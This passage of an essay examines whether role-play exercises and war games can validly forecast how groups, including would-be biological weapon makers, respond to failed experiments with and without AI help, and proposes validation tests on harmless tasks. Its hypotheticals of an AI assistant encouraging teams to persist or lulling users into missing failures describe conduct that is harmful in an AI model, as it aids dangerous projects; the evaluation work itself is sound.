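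Even for decisions, the case closest to an attacking team with a failed step is the one of Green's six where role-play was less accurate than game theorists. The only players were a drug company's board members, who had a common purpose and no opponent in the room. In the other five cases, role-play was right 61% of the time and game theorists 28%. Armstrong suggests calling the method "simulated interaction", because its advantage seems to come from people with conflicting roles responding to each other. But the board role-plays were still right 76% of the time, compared with 34% for unaided judgement. Acting out a decision may therefore help even when everyone is on the same side, though one case can't settle the question.

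Unlike people whose experiment has failed, Green's participants also had a list that included the right answer. Researchers could sort decisions after a failure into four broad kinds (persist, seek help, switch or stop), but doing better than chance would then be too easy a standard. If 80% of teams persist after a first failure, someone who always predicts "persist" will be right 80% of the time without running an exercise, so a useful exercise would have to identify the teams that won't persist.

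A troubleshooting project also involves a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. If an exercise forecast single decisions correctly 62% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get three in a row right only 24% of the time. It might still describe the average team reasonably well, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but it would be a poor way to forecast what a particular group will do.

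Green's role-players also knew whom they were representing. A neutral observer had described a real dispute between identifiable parties, and in the nurses' case the principal negotiator had checked the description and considered it accurate. The organisers of an attacker role-play usually have only a profile of a type of person, and nobody who can tell them whether it is accurate. The finding about expertise may not carry over either, because students can imagine wanting a pay rise, but they need technical knowledge to know what to check when an experiment fails.

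### Are war games evidence at all?

People who run military games have long said that games produce insights, not proof. Rubel agrees but finds this too vague. He argues that knowledge from a game is "indicative", meaning that it can show what might happen and suggest how one thing could lead to another, but is conditional on what the designers put in or left out. He thinks a game can never be truly predictive because war depends on thousands of small events that nobody controls.

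His argument suggests when an exercise is worth running. He draws on John Hanley, who ranks problems by how uncertain they are. At one end are engineering problems, whose elements people understand and can measure. At the other are problems that people understand too poorly to define properly, and Hanley considers games suitable for those. Whether a hose is dirty is an engineering problem, and there are better ways to find out than running an exercise. An exercise is more suitable for studying what a frightened group will do after its third failure, because that problem is much closer to the other end.

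Rubel also warns about the BOGSAT, insiders' slang for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". He doesn't count an event as a war game if its only data are participants' comments. A troubleshooting exercise should pass this test as long as the analysts rely mainly on what players chose under a limited budget. If an expert says in the debrief that AI would help a great deal, that is an opinion the organisers could have collected without running an exercise.

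Political scientists have become more optimistic about games. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend them for rare events and other subjects where evidence is hard to observe, a description that fits biological attacks. They emphasise ecological validity, the extent to which people behave in a test as they would in real life. According to Tecott's review, they think games have more of it than surveys do, because players are immersed in a scenario, respond to each other and face the consequences of their choices. But they advise designers to "strive for realism, not prediction", and suggest using games to explain outcomes.

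Tecott doubts that realism and prediction are so easy to separate. She argues that if repeated games show that some factor causes people to behave in a certain way, researchers should be better able to predict behaviour when that factor is present. She means predicting probabilities, using games that researchers repeat with one thing changed. A randomised comparison of teams with and without AI is that kind of game, so its organisers can't dismiss questions about prediction by saying that they only wanted insight. If the result gives no indication of what people outside the exercise would do, it is hard to see why anyone concerned about attacks should care about it.

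Tecott also doubts the realism of games, and considers it "a leap" to conclude that a game is realistic enough to support claims about the world just because it is more realistic than a survey. She advises against using games where real data are readily available.

According to an article in Lawfare, people often treat exploratory games as though they were analytical. An exploratory game helps people find questions and possibilities, while an analytical game collects data to answer a specific question. Batalis and colleagues were clear that their workshop was exploratory. Its finding that AI made the attackers' plans less efficient is a good reason to investigate further, but it is not an estimate of risk.

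### Fear, time and failures that nobody announces

Experience with military games supports the worry that players who risk nothing will carry on too readily. Rubel reports that players are more aggressive than they would be with lives at stake. In Cold War games, they often lost amphibious forces because they had left the ships exposed, with no subordinate commander to object. Players also know when the game will end, so they don't save anything for the next day. This probably matters most in the last round of a troubleshooting exercise.

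Despite this bias, the difference between players with and without AI may still be about right if both are equally reckless, unless the bias leaves too little room for a difference to appear. Suppose fear would make half of real groups stop after a second failure, and an assistant's encouragement would reduce this to 30%. If 90% of teams in the exercise carry on without AI and 95% with it, the exercise would show a 5-point effect instead of a 20-point one. Organisers could check for this by varying the reward for unspent money and seeing whether the gap between teams with and without AI changes.

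Compressing time matters less when an exercise forecasts a single decision than when it forecasts how long people will persevere. Green's role-players spent 30 to 90 minutes acting out disputes that presumably lasted much longer, and their role-plays still predicted the outcomes fairly well. But an hour, as in Batalis and colleagues' workshop, is too short for people to get tired of a project, even though it is long enough for them to think of ways to misuse a tool.

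Organisers could check how long teams persevere against Righetti's rough estimate that 16% of people who put in a month of work last six months. If eleven of twelve teams are still trying after six simulated months, the players are probably continuing out of politeness to the organisers. The estimate is uncertain, so a modest difference from it wouldn't mean much.

If organizers tell teams about every failure, the exercise measures only how well teams recover from failures they know about. Suppose 20% of teams recover without AI and 50% with it, but people working on a real project notice only 60% of their failures. Real recovery rates would then be 12% without AI and 30% with it. The rate with AI would still be two and a half times as high, but the gain would fall from 30 percentage points to 18. If the assistant's reassurance also caused its users to notice only 40% of their failures, their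 recovery rate would be 20%. If the assistant instead prompted useful checks and its users noticed 80%, the rate would be 40%.

Hiding some failures from the players only partly solves this, because they expect a trick. It may be better to use physical trials to measure how often people notice failures, both with and without AI, and combine those rates with the exercise results. Two people in the Los Alamos pilot apparently failed without noticing, but the pilot was far too small to estimate a rate.

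### Frightening scenarios and too few cases

Some critics object to the scenarios themselves. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that hypothetical AI-enabled biological weapons dominate public discussion while states continue to develop and use chemical weapons. They argue that after the September 2001 attacks, speculative accounts, often by people from other fields, drowned out experts on unconventional weapons. They think this is happening again as the US government cuts its own expertise, and they want policymakers to use more data on current trends.

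Their complaint applies more to how exercises are used than to the method. An exercise can collect data about behaviour, and if most teams fail, the result might well reassure people. But organisers with a limited budget and an audience of officials may be tempted to present the one team that succeeded.

Detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely to be true. The essay *Burdensome Details* describes an experiment in which 68% of participants ranked Ronald Reagan as more likely, as president, to support unwed mothers and cut funds to local governments than to support unwed mothers. The first outcome can't be more likely, because it includes the second. A log of how four friends overcame six setbacks in turn could mislead readers in a similar way, since each added success makes the story more coherent but the whole sequence less probable.

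Calling a scenario "plausible" instead of "probable" may not change how people judge it. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports an experiment with a simulated scenario-planning exercise that found no significant difference between the values people assigned to extreme outcomes under the two words. This doesn't prove that people treat the words as synonyms, but it is a reason not to rely on a disclaimer that a scenario is plausible rather than probable.

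Armstrong expects decision-makers to find role-play forecasts compelling because they are vivid and detailed. He regards this as an advantage, but it can also make a bad forecast persuasive. People can also dismiss a vivid result they dislike, as the executives in New Zealand did. Organisers can reduce both problems by giving readers the share of teams that reached each stage before showing them any team's story, and by including a typical failure alongside a success.

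The shortage of real cases is harder to deal with. A weather forecaster can check hundreds of forecasts of a 30% chance of rain, but there have been very few serious biological weapons programmes. Ouagrham-Gormley's book compares five, two of which succeeded by its definition. These are not the right cases for testing an exercise, partly because none of the programmes had an AI assistant. Even if they were, two successes in five would be only about one and a half times as likely if the true rate were 50% as if it were 20%, which would barely help anyone choose between those forecasts.

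It is also unclear whether older cases are a good guide. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* says that, despite much alarm, terrorists after September 2001 only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. It argues that AI and synthetic biology have changed this, and that terrorists will probably be able to create pathogens, which earlier militants could not do. The historical record supports the claim about crude weapons, but it can't be used to test the prediction about AI and synthetic biology.

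Researchers can get more data from each case by studying decisions instead of final outcomes. Aum Shinrikyo alone made several choices that researchers could try to forecast with an exercise, such as going ahead despite a bad test result and later replacing one programme with another. But choices by the same group under the same leader aren't independent, so ten of them provide much less information than one from each of ten groups.

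### Tests that could settle part of the question

The least demanding test would apply Green's method to technical failures. Researchers would collect accounts of real but harmless projects, such as student experiments or home brewing, and stop each account just after something went wrong. Role-players would act out what happened next, while other people made forecasts by unaided judgement or from similar cases. The researchers would then compare all the forecasts with what the original team did, and with the simple prediction that everyone persists. Green estimated that ten role-play forecasts of one conflict would take the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time, mostly to prepare the description, so the test is practical. Green made this comparison for conflicts, but none of the studies described in earlier sections made it for failed experiments.

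A better test would pair an exercise with a physical trial. The researchers would choose a harmless laboratory task with a short cycle, plant a fault in it and randomly assign people to the exercise or the laboratory, with or without AI. They would run the exercise and publish its forecasts before the laboratory work began. The forecasts should cover the overall uplift, which remedies people choose, how many attempts they make and when they stop.

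Recording all of that would show where a wrong forecast came from. Suppose the adjudicators in the brewing exercise give soaking a 30% chance of working, which produces an uplift of −8 points. In the physical trial, people choose their remedies in the same proportions, but soaking works 80% of the time and the uplift is +12. The players would have predicted the real choices correctly, but the exercise's main result, the uplift, would have the wrong sign. If the choices differed instead, better adjudicators wouldn't fix the problem.

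If an exercise can't predict how ordinary people do on a harmless experiment, there is little reason to trust its predictions about secretive people attempting a harder one. A good result on the harmless task would be less informative. It wouldn't prove that an exercise about weapons was valid, because the volunteers in the physical trial would also have nothing to hide or fear.

None of the groups that ran the attacker role-plays and planning trials described earlier reports having followed this sequence. The closest equivalent is the survey by Parry and colleagues, which compared forecasts of how novices would do in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with the physical results. The forecasts were far too optimistic, but the people who made them hadn't taken part in an exercise. The UK AI Security Institute has run both a planning trial and laboratory studies, but its report gives no laboratory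 success rates that outsiders could compare with the plan scores.

Researchers could also test adjudicators on past cases. Small Wars Journal's *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming* suggests checking a war game by replaying a historical battle with a known outcome. It warns that a correct result doesn't confirm every simplifying assumption. Two mistakes could cancel out, for example. A troubleshooting exercise could use old laboratory records with identifying details changed. Adjudicators would read what a team tried and estimate the chance that it worked. If their estimates are accurate, about 30% of the remedies they rated at 30% should have succeeded.

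With 50 such remedies, the standard error would be about 6.5 percentage points. That sample is large enough to detect adjudicators who say 30% when the true rate is 50%, but not reliably when it is 40%. The records would need careful selection, because people tend to write up remedies that worked and leave out those that didn't. Adjudicators might also recognise a case. Even with Green's disguises, one game theorist recognised the artists' protest, and one student recognised the steel case but couldn't remember the decision. The reports on the exercises and trials described earlier don't mention testing their experts in this way.

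Repeating an exercise with new adjudicators would show how much the result depends on who makes the rulings. The first round requires no new players, because a second panel can rule on the same written descriptions. The organisers would have to rerun later rounds, because a different ruling would have led the team to do something else.

Several of the studies described earlier did part of this test by using more than one expert for each plan. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the operational and technical experts disagreed widely about the biological plans. But that study used a single mixed panel and did not repeat the exercise with a new one.

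Agreement between panels is reassuring only if they reached their views separately. Rubel describes a military organisation that combined findings from many games and gave more weight to those that came up often. Because the same senior people attended many of the games and made similar comments each time, their opinions gained weight through repetition. Specialists in a narrow field may also have trained in the same laboratories and read the same papers, so two panels could share a mistake about a remedy. Repeating the rulings can show that a result is unstable, but only physical work can show whether the remedy works as the adjudicators expect.
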